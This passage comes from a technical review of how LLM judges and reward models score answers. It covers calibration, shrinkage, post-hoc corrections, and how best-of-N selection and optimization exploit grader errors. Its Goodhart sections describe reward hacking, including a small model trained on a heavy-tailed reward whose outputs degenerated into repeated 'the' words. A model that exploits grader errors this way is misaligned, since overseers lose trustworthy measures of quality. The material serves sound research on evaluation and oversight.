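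In their experiments, training Qwen3-8B with the reward used by Damani and colleagues lowered its calibration error but did not improve its ability to separate correct from incorrect answers. The training mostly moved probability among a few common confidence values. The trained model's success rate was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

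They fix this by adding a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model writes 50 answers to each question. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the share of the 50 that are correct and the answer's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its correct answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3, so the average target across the 50 answers is 0.6. The training set has the same number of examples for each target value, so the model learns to use the whole range. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

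In the same way, sampling can hold back a grader that writes its score, even if the score it gives most often is not high. Garg and colleagues found that their grader's ratings clustered around 5 out of 10 at one stage of training. They responded by allowing longer reasoning, removing the hardest problems and adding a small reward for varied output.

A grader can avoid this problem more easily, because the answers it judges and their labels are fixed. It can sample its reasoning and then output a probability directly, so that cross-entropy can adjust the probability without the grader first having to sample a better one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes this kind of output for answering models. The rise from 0.88 to 0.98 is therefore a good reason to distrust the confidence of graders trained only on verdicts, but it doesn't show how overconfident they are. Reinforcement learning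 with a suitable reward and output need not have this effect.

### Does any objective aim at unbiased scores?

None of the objectives above trains a model to give scores that are unbiased given true quality. Squared error and the proper scoring rules train it to report a conditional mean or probability, Bradley–Terry a preference probability, and verdict rewards the most likely verdict. An objective for unbiased scores would have to group the training answers by true quality and penalise the average error in each group. But developers have only noisy ratings to group by, and grouping by those makes even a perfect grader's scores look compressed, so this objective would stretch the scores too far.

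Corrections toward unbiasedness therefore come after training. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for instance, includes a judge's error rates in the calculation of a model's pass rate, much as the Rogan–Gladen estimator does. For a score on a scale, one can undo the shrinkage. In the running example, a calibrated 6.5 becomes 5 + 1.5/0.5 = 8. This restores the raw score, including all its noise.

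This requires the right shrinkage factor for each kind of answer. The earlier pair had raw scores of 8 and 7, shrinkage factors of 0.2 and 0.8, and calibrated scores of 5.6 and 6.6. Dividing both calibrated scores' deviations from the mean of 5 by a common factor of 0.5 gives scores of 6.2 and 8.2 instead of the unbiased 8 and 7, which reverses the order of the two answers.

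## What prompted LLM judges produce

Developers rarely fit a prompted LLM judge to the scale it uses. The prompt describes the levels, and how the judge applies them depends on its earlier training. Many judges use a narrower range of scores than people do, which could be sensible shrinkage or error.

The two regression slopes help tell these apart. If a judge shrinks its scores correctly, its average score equals the average human rating and the slope of ratings on scores is 1. Shrinkage and noisy ratings both lower the slope of scores on ratings, so a low slope there is not evidence of a fault.

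### Learner essays marked a level too low

Rao and Callison-Burch compared four judges with trained raters on 258 essays by English learners. The judges were three LLMs and Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Two raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary, and the label for each trait was the average of their scores, with halves rounded up.

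The slope of the judges' scores on the labels ranged from 0.29 for one version of Jev to 0.44 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The slope of one rater's scores on the other's was 0.50, but comparing these slopes understates how compressed the judges' scores are relative to a person's, because the label averages two ratings and so is less noisy than one. If the raters make independent errors of equal size, a slope of 0.50 means that half the variance of one rating is noise. Averaging two ratings halves the noise variance, so two thirds of the label's variance reflects true quality, and a third rater's scores would have a slope of about 0.67 on the label. (Rounding lowers this slightly.) Dividing the judges' slopes by 0.67 suggests that their scores rise by only 0.4 to 0.7 levels when true quality rises by one, so they are not unbiased.

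Prompted LLM judges don't seem to be calibrated either. Scores from the main version of Jev had a slope of 0.37 on the labels and an average rank correlation of 0.48 with the raters. If the ordinary correlation is similar, the slope of labels on scores is about 0.48² / 0.37, or 0.6, whereas calibration requires a slope of 1. A calibrated judge with this much noise would use an even narrower range of scores.

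The larger problem was that Jev and the three LLMs scored the essays an average of 0.8 to 1.3 levels below the labels. Rounding halves up explains only about a quarter of a level. Level 4 or 5 made up 36% of the labels, but no more than about 4% of any of these judges' scores. The judges gave level 1 between 30 and 376 times, though it appeared only once in the 1,548 labels, so they were not avoiding both ends of the scale. Moving all of Jev's scores up one level raised its exact agreement with the labels from 13.4% to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% agreement between the two raters.

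Judging these essays by the standards of a different population could lower their average score, whereas shrinking the scores toward their average could not. The raters had trained on essays by learners, but the judges had only the level descriptions and a note that level 5 meant "native-like facility". Scores for chatbot replies fit this explanation. The wording for "engaging" was the same for two sets of conversations, but the judges scored 0.7 to 1.0 levels below the raters on one set and at most 0.3 below on the other, whose raters gave the top level much less often.

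Rao and Callison-Burch call their account exploratory because they did not test it by changing the prompts. One result also counts against it. Perplexity's Decider, a second decision model, matched the labels exactly up to 51.0% of the time on the same essays and descriptions, with no shift.

### Brazilian essays and the harshness of judges

Judges also differ greatly in how harshly they score. *LLM Judges as Raters* registered its main tests before collecting data, then had 12 judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's ENEM exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. All 12 judges' scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, so a developer who compared judges only by correlation would have missed this difference.

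Such differences are much larger than those between trained people. On four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, the raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges' highest and lowest averages differed by 15% to 33%. Asking a judge several times makes its score more stable but no less harsh.

The published figures are enough to estimate both slopes for the Brazilian essays. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points. The judges' scores had one of about 137, and the average correlation was 0.515. This gives

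- slope of judge scores on human scores: 0.515 × 137 / 180 = 0.39
- slope of human scores on judge scores: 0.515 × 180 / 137 = 0.68

A calibrated judge with this correlation would have a standard deviation of only 0.515 × 180, or 93 points. The judges used a narrower range than people did, but on average it was still about one and a half times as wide as calibration requires. When a judge scored an essay 100 points above that judge's average, the human score was about 68 points above the human average. The narrower range therefore brought the judges closer to calibration, but their harshness was simply an error.

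### Sorting by one rater and comparing with another

On these essays, the judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Part of this difference comes from the judges' general harshness. Without it, their scores would be about 139 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and about 139 below for the strongest.

By a rough calculation, noise in the human scores could explain about half of that gap. Suppose that 70% of the variance in the human scores is real and the rest is noise. (The paired raters of the English essays had correlations of 0.62 to 0.77.) In a bell curve, the top fifth averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, which is 252 points here. The true scores of those essays would then average about 176 points above the mean, and luck would account for the other 76. An unbiased judge would therefore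 score the top fifth about 76 points below the human scores on average, and the bottom fifth about 76 points above.

The check with two raters removes this effect because it sorts the essays by one rater's scores and compares the judge with the other rater. In the example, an unbiased judge and the second rater would both put the top group 176 points above the mean, so the gap would be zero. Noisy sorting can make a real gap look smaller, but it can't create one.

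The results differed across the four sets of English essays. On two of them, all 11 judges' scores rose less with quality than the second rater's did, by a median of 0.72 points on one set's 5-point range and 3.28 on the other's 12-point range. The third set showed no compression. On the fourth, which consists of long stories, the pattern reversed. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that compressed scores on one task will compress them on a new one.

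Even a calibrated judge would show compression in this check, so a test of calibration has to group the essays by the judge's score instead.

### Clock drawings and the ends of the scale

The choice of grouping matters in medicine too. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and three other models score clock drawings, a common test for cognitive impairment, from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). The researchers chose 597 drawings, about 100 for each human score, to have enough at both ends of the scale to measure the errors there.

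GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues call this central tendency. Some of it is unavoidable, since a score for the worst drawings can only be wrong by being too high. But the same limit applied to an image model trained on such drawings, which erred toward the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. Their slopes differed by only about 0.05.

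When the drawings are grouped by the score GPT-5 gave them, its 5s were too high on average, even though it gave too few of them to the best drawings. It gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved one and to 26 that deserved a 4, so the drawings it scored 5 deserved less than 4.5 on average. Its zeros were much more reliable, with 34 going to drawings that deserved a 0 and only 2 to drawings that deserved a 1. These figures apply to the balanced test set and would change in a clinic with a different mix of patients.

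Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt cut GPT-5's mean absolute error from 0.67 to 0.56 levels. The share of true fives it scored correctly rose from 22% to 52%, but the share of true zeros rose only from 35% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues also removed the medical terms from the prompt to test whether caution about diagnosis was causing the errors. The error rose to 0.82, so caution probably wasn't the cause.

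### Crowding near the top

Judges of chatbot answers often have the opposite fault from the essay judges and give nearly everything a high score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts, one at a time. On a ten-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

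The data contain only preferences, so they can't show whether those answers deserve a 7. The clearer problem is that the judges often gave both answers in a pair the same score. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50% of pairs and tied the two in another 42%. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27%. Scores also changed from call to call. Even the most consistent judges repeated their most common score for an answer only 70% to 80% of the time.

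Stretching the scores can undo uniform shrinkage, but it can't separate ties. If the judge gives two answers an 8, any correction based on the score alone will give both the same new score.

### The most likely number or the mean

The judge may still have information that separates tied answers. Before it writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. Writing a single number discards most of this information, while the mean of the distribution keeps more of it:

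score = Σ n × p(n)

Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, and another answer the same scores with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the means are 8.2 and 7.8. The mean is also the same on every call. If the judge's probabilities are right given its evidence, the mean is the posterior mean and is therefore calibrated, while the most likely score generally isn't.

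Girrbach and colleagues found that scores from these probabilities chose the better of two answers at least as often as the written ten-point score, raising average accuracy by up to five percentage points. On benchmarks with a rating for each answer, the mean and the written score did about equally well, with correlations near 0.6 for strong judges. Another method asks the judge whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. These scores clustered near 0 and 1 and correlated much less with the ratings.

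The mean is unreliable when the probabilities used to compute it are poor. Qwen3 14B's probabilities were poor enough that Girrbach and colleagues got better results by training a small linear model on its internal activations. Their method also requires the judge to answer without first writing out its reasoning. If a judge reasons first, the developer can have it produce several scores and average them.

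Rao and Callison-Burch separated the effect of how the question is asked from the effect of how a rating is computed from the judge's probabilities. On ratings of single chatbot replies, one version of Jev reported the most likely level and matched the human label 56.2% of the time. A second version, which asked about the levels differently and reported the rounded mean, matched it 66.7% of the time. Taking the most likely level from the second version's probabilities still gave 64.6%, while taking the mean from the first version's gave 55.4%, so most of the improvement came from better probabilities.

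### Corrections and their targets

Developers can also correct the scores afterwards, using a sample of answers that people have rated. The simplest correction adds a constant. On the Brazilian essays, a constant fitted to 100 human scores cut the judges' root mean squared error from 191 points to 160. With only ten human scores, the error fell to 167.

Adding a constant to a judge's scores can remove its harshness but not its disagreement with people about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, essays that people had passed but Amazon's Nova Lite failed made up 56% of the sample. Adding a constant reduced this share to 10%, but the share that people had failed and the judge passed rose from 1% to 16%.

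More flexible corrections have different targets. Linear regression fits the line that best predicts the human score from the judge's score, so it aims at calibration. Isotonic regression has the same aim but fits a series of steps that never go down, which lets it follow a curve. Quantile matching aims at the distribution of human scores. If a judge's score is higher than 90% of its other scores, the method replaces it with the human score that is higher than 90% of human scores:

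corrected score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(score))

Here F_J and F_H give the share of judge scores and human scores at or below a given value. The formula doesn't depend on which human score belongs to which answer, so it would give even random scores the same distribution as the human scores.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* warns about this missing information and adds that quantile matching may turn a high score into a low one. The new score can be far from the human score for that answer, but quantile matching never reverses the order of two answers.

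The loss of accuracy from quantile matching depends on the correlation r between judge and human scores. If σ is the standard deviation of the human scores, a regression line has a root mean squared error of σ√(1 − r²). Rescaling the judge's scores to the human mean and spread gives an error of σ√(2(1 − r)), which is larger unless r = 1. For the Brazilian essays, with σ = 180 and r = 0.515, the errors are 154 and 177 points.

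The measured errors were 154 points for a fitted line and 178 for quantile matching. *LLM Judges as Raters* attributes the second figure to overfitting, but the formula predicts it even without overfitting. Matching the spread also reduces the slope of human scores on corrected scores to r, so an essay with a corrected score 100 points above the average would have a human score only about 52 points above it. The corrected scores then have the same distribution as the human scores but are no longer calibrated.

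*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 corrections on five sets of human ratings, all on a five-point scale. The main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models. The table combines the paper's median results with those for the Brazilian essays. The last column measures how far, on average, the scores would have to move to match the human distribution.

| Correction | Root mean squared error, Brazilian essays | Mean absolute error, five datasets | Distance from the human distribution, five datasets |
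|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Constant | 160 | – | – |
| Fitted line | 154 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Quantile matching | 178 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The linear and isotonic fits reduced the error by more than a quarter but brought the distribution no closer to the human one. This is expected with a noisy judge, whose calibrated scores should vary less than human scores. Quantile matching came much closer to the human distribution, and a version that used each judge's whole probability distribution came closer still, at 0.24.

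Quantile matching also had a slightly lower absolute error than regression. This doesn't contradict the formulas, which concern squared error and so favor the mean. Absolute error is lowest at the median, so a small advantage there doesn't show that the scores are better calibrated.

None of these corrections makes a judge much better at telling better answers from worse ones. In Subasic and colleagues' comparison, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. Corrections also worked poorly on BiGGen Bench, where every task has its own rubric. A single correction curve can't fit a judge that is harsh under some rubrics and lenient under others.

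When there are many rubrics and few ratings for each, a hierarchical Bayesian method can help by combining a rubric's own ratings, even if there are only five, with information from the other rubrics. Raj's method does the same for raters. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* describes the method for rubrics and compares its linear correction, for a single rubric, with a neural network that can learn a nonlinear one.

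| | Mean absolute error, 100 ratings | Mean absolute error, 1,500 ratings | Mismatch with the reference distribution, 100 ratings | Mismatch with the reference distribution, 1,500 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian line | 0.356 | 0.359 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Neural network | 0.340 | 0.320 | 0.058 | 0.026 |

The line had stopped improving by 100 ratings, while the network kept improving. But the judge in this test was synthetic, and the reference scores came from GPT-4 instead of people. The judge's scores were computed from the reference scores with a formula that included a curve no straight line can fit, so the network's advantage was partly built in. The network also ran on only one random draw of the data. Over 50 draws, the line's error had a standard deviation of 0.023, larger than the network's lead at 100 ratings.

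A low fitted slope can also be a sign of a poor judge. The paper suggests investigating the prompt if there is more than a 5% chance that the slope is below 0.3, on the grounds that the judge's scores would then hardly track human ratings. But a judge that ranks answers well and exaggerates the differences between them can also produce a low slope, so the correlation is worth checking too.

Any correction needs refitting when the judge changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 had. If a school had switched versions without refitting, its students' writing would have appeared to decline by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed this change, but detecting the 19-point drop from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would have taken about 100 essays.

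## What a very high score says about true quality

In the running example, expected quality rises by half a point for every point of raw score, however high the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule in an appendix. If true quality θ and the error ε are independent and both follow bell curves, a score of s implies

E[θ | θ + ε = s] = E[θ] + B × (s − E[θ] − E[ε])

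where B is the shrinkage factor. Quality and score then have a joint bell-shaped distribution, so the best prediction of quality is a straight line in the score, with a slope of B. Nearly the same rule holds for errors of any shape if they are small and bounded.

Under this rule a higher score always implies better expected quality, so picking the top scorer from more candidates should never lower expected quality. But Gao and colleagues trained small reward models to imitate a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement, and found that as they selected harder for the small models' scores, the gold score rose and then fell. They concluded that the errors must break the rule's assumptions, most likely because the small models were scoring answers unlike those they had trained on.

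### The shape of the errors

The straight line depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose quality still follows a bell curve and the errors still average zero with a standard deviation of 1, but the errors are no longer bell-shaped. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error about four times less likely. With Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom, doubling an already large error makes it only about 16 times less likely, however large it was. Student-t errors are heavy-tailed, while bell-shaped and Laplace errors are light-tailed.

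| Raw score | Expected quality, bell-shaped errors | Expected quality, Laplace errors | Expected quality, Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

A raw score of 15 could come from an answer worth 6 with an error of 9, or from an answer worth 5 with an error of 10. If errors follow a bell curve, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, so the score is strong evidence that the answer is worth 6 rather than 5. With Laplace errors the factor is about 4, and with Student-t errors it is only 1.5. In that case, a raw 15 mostly shows that the grader made a huge mistake, and the answer is probably close to average.

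Misleading scores are also more common when errors have heavy tails. The highest of 64 raw scores exceeds 10 in about one batch in eight with Student-t errors, compared with one in 80 with bell-shaped errors.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied an extreme case, in which a policy's average score grows without limit while its true quality stays no better than the starting model's. They proved that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, such policies exist at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, so a KL penalty cannot rule them out.

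The construction is simple. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³ for large t. A policy can produce such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behave like the starting model. Its average score rises by at least about 10, because it gets more than t points a share 10/t of the time. The KL divergence is at most about

(10/t) × log(10t²)

which is 0.16 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. The policy changes so few of its answers that its average quality hardly moves. With bell-shaped scores, raising the average by 10 standard deviations would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

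Kwa and colleagues also considered a simpler kind of selection, which keeps only answers that score at least t, and assumed that the error is independent of quality. As t rises, the expected quality of the surviving answers returns to the average if the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than quality's. It grows without limit if the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit.

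They state a similar guarantee for training with a KL penalty, that true quality grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero if errors are light-tailed and independent. The theorem wrongly includes Laplace errors. These have exponential tails, so no optimal policy exists once the penalty is small enough, and the guarantee needs tails thinner than exponential.

The results on heavy tails show that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. In one demonstration, Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model on a reward that included a heavy-tailed term based on how many times an answer used "the". The answers were reasonable early in training, but later they consisted largely of "the" and scored over a billion. A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this, though capping the reward can do harm where rare large gains are real, as in stock trading.

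Best-of-N cannot exploit heavy tails as freely, because its KL divergence from the starting model grows only as log N. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers scores whose chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^k), for some positive k. The average winning score then grows no faster than (log N)^(1/k). The paper concludes that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But limiting the score doesn't keep quality from falling, and the bound doesn't apply to Student-t errors because their tails are too heavy. When Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N with Student-t or lognormal errors, quality usually peaked at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined.

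### Quality with an upper limit

Most grading scales have a top, so quality cannot grow without limit. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what extreme scores imply when quality is bounded and the error is independent of it. The answer depends on one number, λ, the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. As the score rises, expected quality approaches

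E[θ × e^(λθ)] / E[e^(λθ)]

This is the average quality after giving an answer of quality θ a weight of e^(λθ).

- With bell-shaped errors, λ is infinite and expected quality approaches the top of the scale.
- With Laplace errors, λ is a positive number and expected quality levels off between the average and the top.
- With heavy-tailed errors, λ is zero and expected quality returns to the average.

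Suppose half of all answers are correct, correct answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, and the Laplace errors have λ = 1. Even a very high score then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only e, which raises the probability from 50% to at most 73%.

When errors have heavy tails, some finite N is best if any N beats a random choice. In the same pass-or-fail setting, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 for Student-t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 for three degrees, and 22 to 24 for five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes the best N, though it reduces the benefit of selection.

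With bell-shaped errors, adding candidates always helps, but slowly. If quality varies continuously, the distance from the top of the scale shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N), where N is the number of candidates. Halving that distance means raising N to the fourth power, for example from 64 to about 17 million.

### Unbiased scores that pick bad answers

Each grader above is unbiased, because its errors average zero at every level of quality. That gives no protection against misleadingly high scores, which depend on the extreme errors rather than the average. If errors vary more for bad answers than for good ones, choosing the highest-scoring answers can be worse than picking at random, even when the errors are bell-shaped.

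Suppose half of all answers are correct. Correct answers have scores that average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have scores that average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The grader is unbiased, and it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 71% of the time. But scores far above 1 come mostly from wrong answers:

| Score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is correct | 69% | 60% | 37% | 12% |

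Best-of-N therefore helps at first and then does harm:

| Candidates (N) | 1 | 5 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner is correct | 50% | 65% | 50% | 21% |

Gui and colleagues prove a general version. If the errors are bell-shaped and their spread depends on quality, then as N grows, best-of-N ends up returning answers of whatever quality has the widest errors. At an extreme score s, the spread affects the log-likelihood in proportion to s², while quality affects it only in proportion to s, so the spread matters more. If the errors are equally wide at the top and bottom of the scale and narrower in between, the spread favors neither end, and best-of-N returns top-quality answers because they need smaller errors to reach the same score. Best-of-N ends up returning bad answers when their errors are the widest.

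Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed the pass-or-fail case as a contest between the highest score among the correct answers and the highest among the wrong ones. With few candidates, the averages decide the contest, and with many, the spreads do. They estimate that wrong answers catch up at about

N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

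In the example this is e², or about 7, which is close to the best N of 5. It is a rough guide to the N beyond which more answers stop helping. Their theory also implies slower progress when correct answers do tend to get the highest scores. With a perfect selector, the failure rate falls exponentially as N grows, but with bell-shaped scores and a wider spread for correct answers, it falls only as a power of N.

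In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give another example of unbiased errors. Quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers with a quality between −1 and 1 get a bell-shaped error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all other answers get no error. As t rises, the expected quality of answers scoring at least t approaches 1, although they say it approaches 0.

With a cutoff of 20, an answer scored without error passes only if its quality is at least 20, which is far less likely than an answer with quality near 0 getting an error of about 20. Nearly all the answers that pass therefore have a quality between −1 and 1. Within that range, an answer with quality 1 needs an error of 19, while an answer with quality −1 needs an error of 21, which is about 22,000 times less likely. The answers that pass have an average quality of about 0.77, and this average approaches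 1 as the cutoff rises.

The footnote's argument still holds after the correction. With independent errors of this shape, expected quality would grow without limit, but here it stays below 1 while the score keeps rising. Selection is still better than a random choice in this example. If the wide errors instead affected answers with a quality between −2 and −1, the limit would be −1, which is worse than a random choice.

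### Recalibration that changes the order

In the Student-t example, full calibration turns a raw 15 into 5.4 and a raw 8 into 6.5, so the answer that scored 8 ranks higher. An implausibly high score gets a low estimate because it is better evidence of a grading error than of a good answer.

In the pass-or-fail example, the chance that an answer is correct peaks at 69%, at a score of 1.8. A program that ranks by this chance will pick the candidate whose score is closest to 1.8. With 64 candidates, at least one nearly always scores close to 1.8, so the winner is correct about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the candidate with the highest raw score. No other rule based on these scores could do better, because the chance of being correct is no higher than 69% at any score.

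A strictly increasing correction can't change which response scores highest. This is true of a fitted line with a positive slope, a temperature applied to the log odds, and most quantile matching.

Isotonic regression is a partial exception, because it can merge scores. Its curve never goes down, so the best it can do in the example is give every score above about 1.15 the same value, 67%. If the program breaks ties at random, the winner among 64 candidates is correct about 67% of the time, nearly as often as with full calibration. The benefit disappears if the program breaks ties by raw score instead.

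The curve is hard to learn at very high scores. In the Student-t example, a random sample of 1,000 answers contains about two with raw scores above 10. A developer who wants to know what such scores mean should have people label many of the highest-scoring answers instead of relying on a random sample.

### Which scores best-of-N depends on

Gui and colleagues use a formula that shows how much best-of-N depends on the top of the range. Let u be an answer's position in the score ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the expected quality of answers at that position. The expected quality of the best of N is

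∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The factor N × u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's position. For N = 1 it is the same everywhere, and for large N nearly all its weight is near 1. For N = 64, the weight above the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%. So just under half of the expected quality depends on the top 1% of scores.

A test that averages over all answers can easily miss a fault among the highest-scoring ones. If every answer in the top 1% by score were wrong instead of correct, average accuracy would fall by one percentage point, but best-of-64 accuracy would fall by 47 percentage points.

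The formula also shows when adding candidates can lower the winner's average quality. A new candidate changes the result only if it beats the current winner, so the effect of going from N to N + 1 candidates depends mostly on how Q changes near position N/(N + 1). If Q never falls, adding candidates never lowers the winner's average quality. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the winner's average quality does the same as N grows, so a developer can stop as soon as an extra candidate no longer helps.

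### Simulated errors

Gui and colleagues tested the theory in 162 simulated settings, which combined three distributions of quality, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and quality. For each setting they drew 20,000 batches of 512 candidates.

| Distribution of quality | Quality clearly falls by N = 512 | Plateau or unclear | Still highest at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
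| Uniform | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| Pass or fail | 28 | 19 | 7 |
| Bell curve | 17 | 6 | 31 |

With uniformly distributed quality, which satisfies the theory's assumptions, quality never fell as N grew when errors were normal or Laplace. It always fell when errors followed a Student-t distribution with up to six degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. Quality fell less often when it was normally distributed, because a normal distribution has no upper limit and includes some exceptional answers.

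A more accurate grader delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, increasing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 raised the best N from 12 to 32 and reduced the eventual loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality.

In 12 further settings, the grader's errors were bell-shaped, with a spread that depended on the answer's quality. In the six where good answers had the widest errors, the winner's quality was still rising at N = 512. In the six where bad answers had the widest errors, quality fell in four, and in the worst case the winner was worse than a random answer. One of those four graders ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, so a grader can rank well overall even when its highest scores are unreliable.

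### A failure on MATH-500

To test real reward models, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored each answer, once with the question and once without it. Of the 16 combinations of reward model, problem set, and whether the question was included, only Tulu-3 8B scoring MATH-500 answers without the questions showed a clear fall.

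The researchers then tried two other inputs for this model, keeping the candidates the same. One replaced the question with a note saying it had been omitted, and the other paired each answer with the wrong question.

| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Pairs ranked correctly | Accuracy of the top 1% minus the average (points) | Best N | Loss from the best N to N = 256 (points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
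| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Note in place of the question | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

Replacing the missing question with a note largely restored the top of the ranking, so the missing question does not explain the failure by itself. The answer-only input had also changed the format by presenting the answer as the user's message instead of the assistant's. That may have mattered more, in which case the failure is weak evidence about reward models given input in the usual format.

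### How often real reward models fail at the top

Gui and colleagues also used a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. It covers five tasks: competition maths, graduate-level science questions, multiple-choice exams, following instructions, and Python programming. Thirteen reward models had scored the answers, which gave 65 combinations of task and reward model.

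In six of the 65, all in programming, the top eighth of answers by score was less accurate than the average answer. The reward model Eurus-RM-7B did best at N = 2 and had lost 5.9 points of accuracy by N = 32. For four other reward models, a random answer was better than the highest-scoring of any number of answers. One of them, Starling-7B, lost 16.5 points by N = 32.

The wrong programs with top scores looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and include documentation. These differences are consistent with the reward models rewarding polish, but they don't prove it.

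The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. The programs Eurus scored highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku did.

Two other papers suggest the problem is more common. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers to each problem with six reward models and found that wrong answers often had lower average scores but a wider spread, which is the dangerous pattern in the pass-or-fail example. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) raised N to 1,024 on maths and multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy typically peaked and then declined.

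These findings may be compatible with rare failures at N = 32. If the wrong answers in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1.5, Yano and colleagues' formula would put the turning point near 270,000 candidates. A wider spread among wrong answers is therefore a concern only if the difference is large or N is very high.

Hsu and colleagues also estimated how heavy the scores' tails were and found large differences between prompts. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and a "heavy tail" means that many answers score close to 1. This measure doesn't show how often the reward model makes extreme errors.

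### What the tail of the scores can't show

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, Starling 7B and a smaller one built on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores roughly followed a bell curve on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. On random strings of text, the Pythia model's scores also looked bell-shaped, but it was unclear whether Starling's had a heavy tail.

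They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from Starling. The highest score they found was 2.2, compared with an average of about 0.3, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write that text. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 from Llama, so this search gave no support to the catastrophic scenario.

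This was reasonable evidence against heavy-tailed scores in the reward models of the time, but light-tailed scores do not make a grader safe, because the distribution of scores doesn't show whether the top answers are correct. Starling 7B is one of the models that later failed on programming with only 32 candidates. Kwa and colleagues suspected that errors depend on quality, and used this to explain why Gao and colleagues had seen true quality fall even though open reward models seemed to have light tails.

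### Checking the top and capping N

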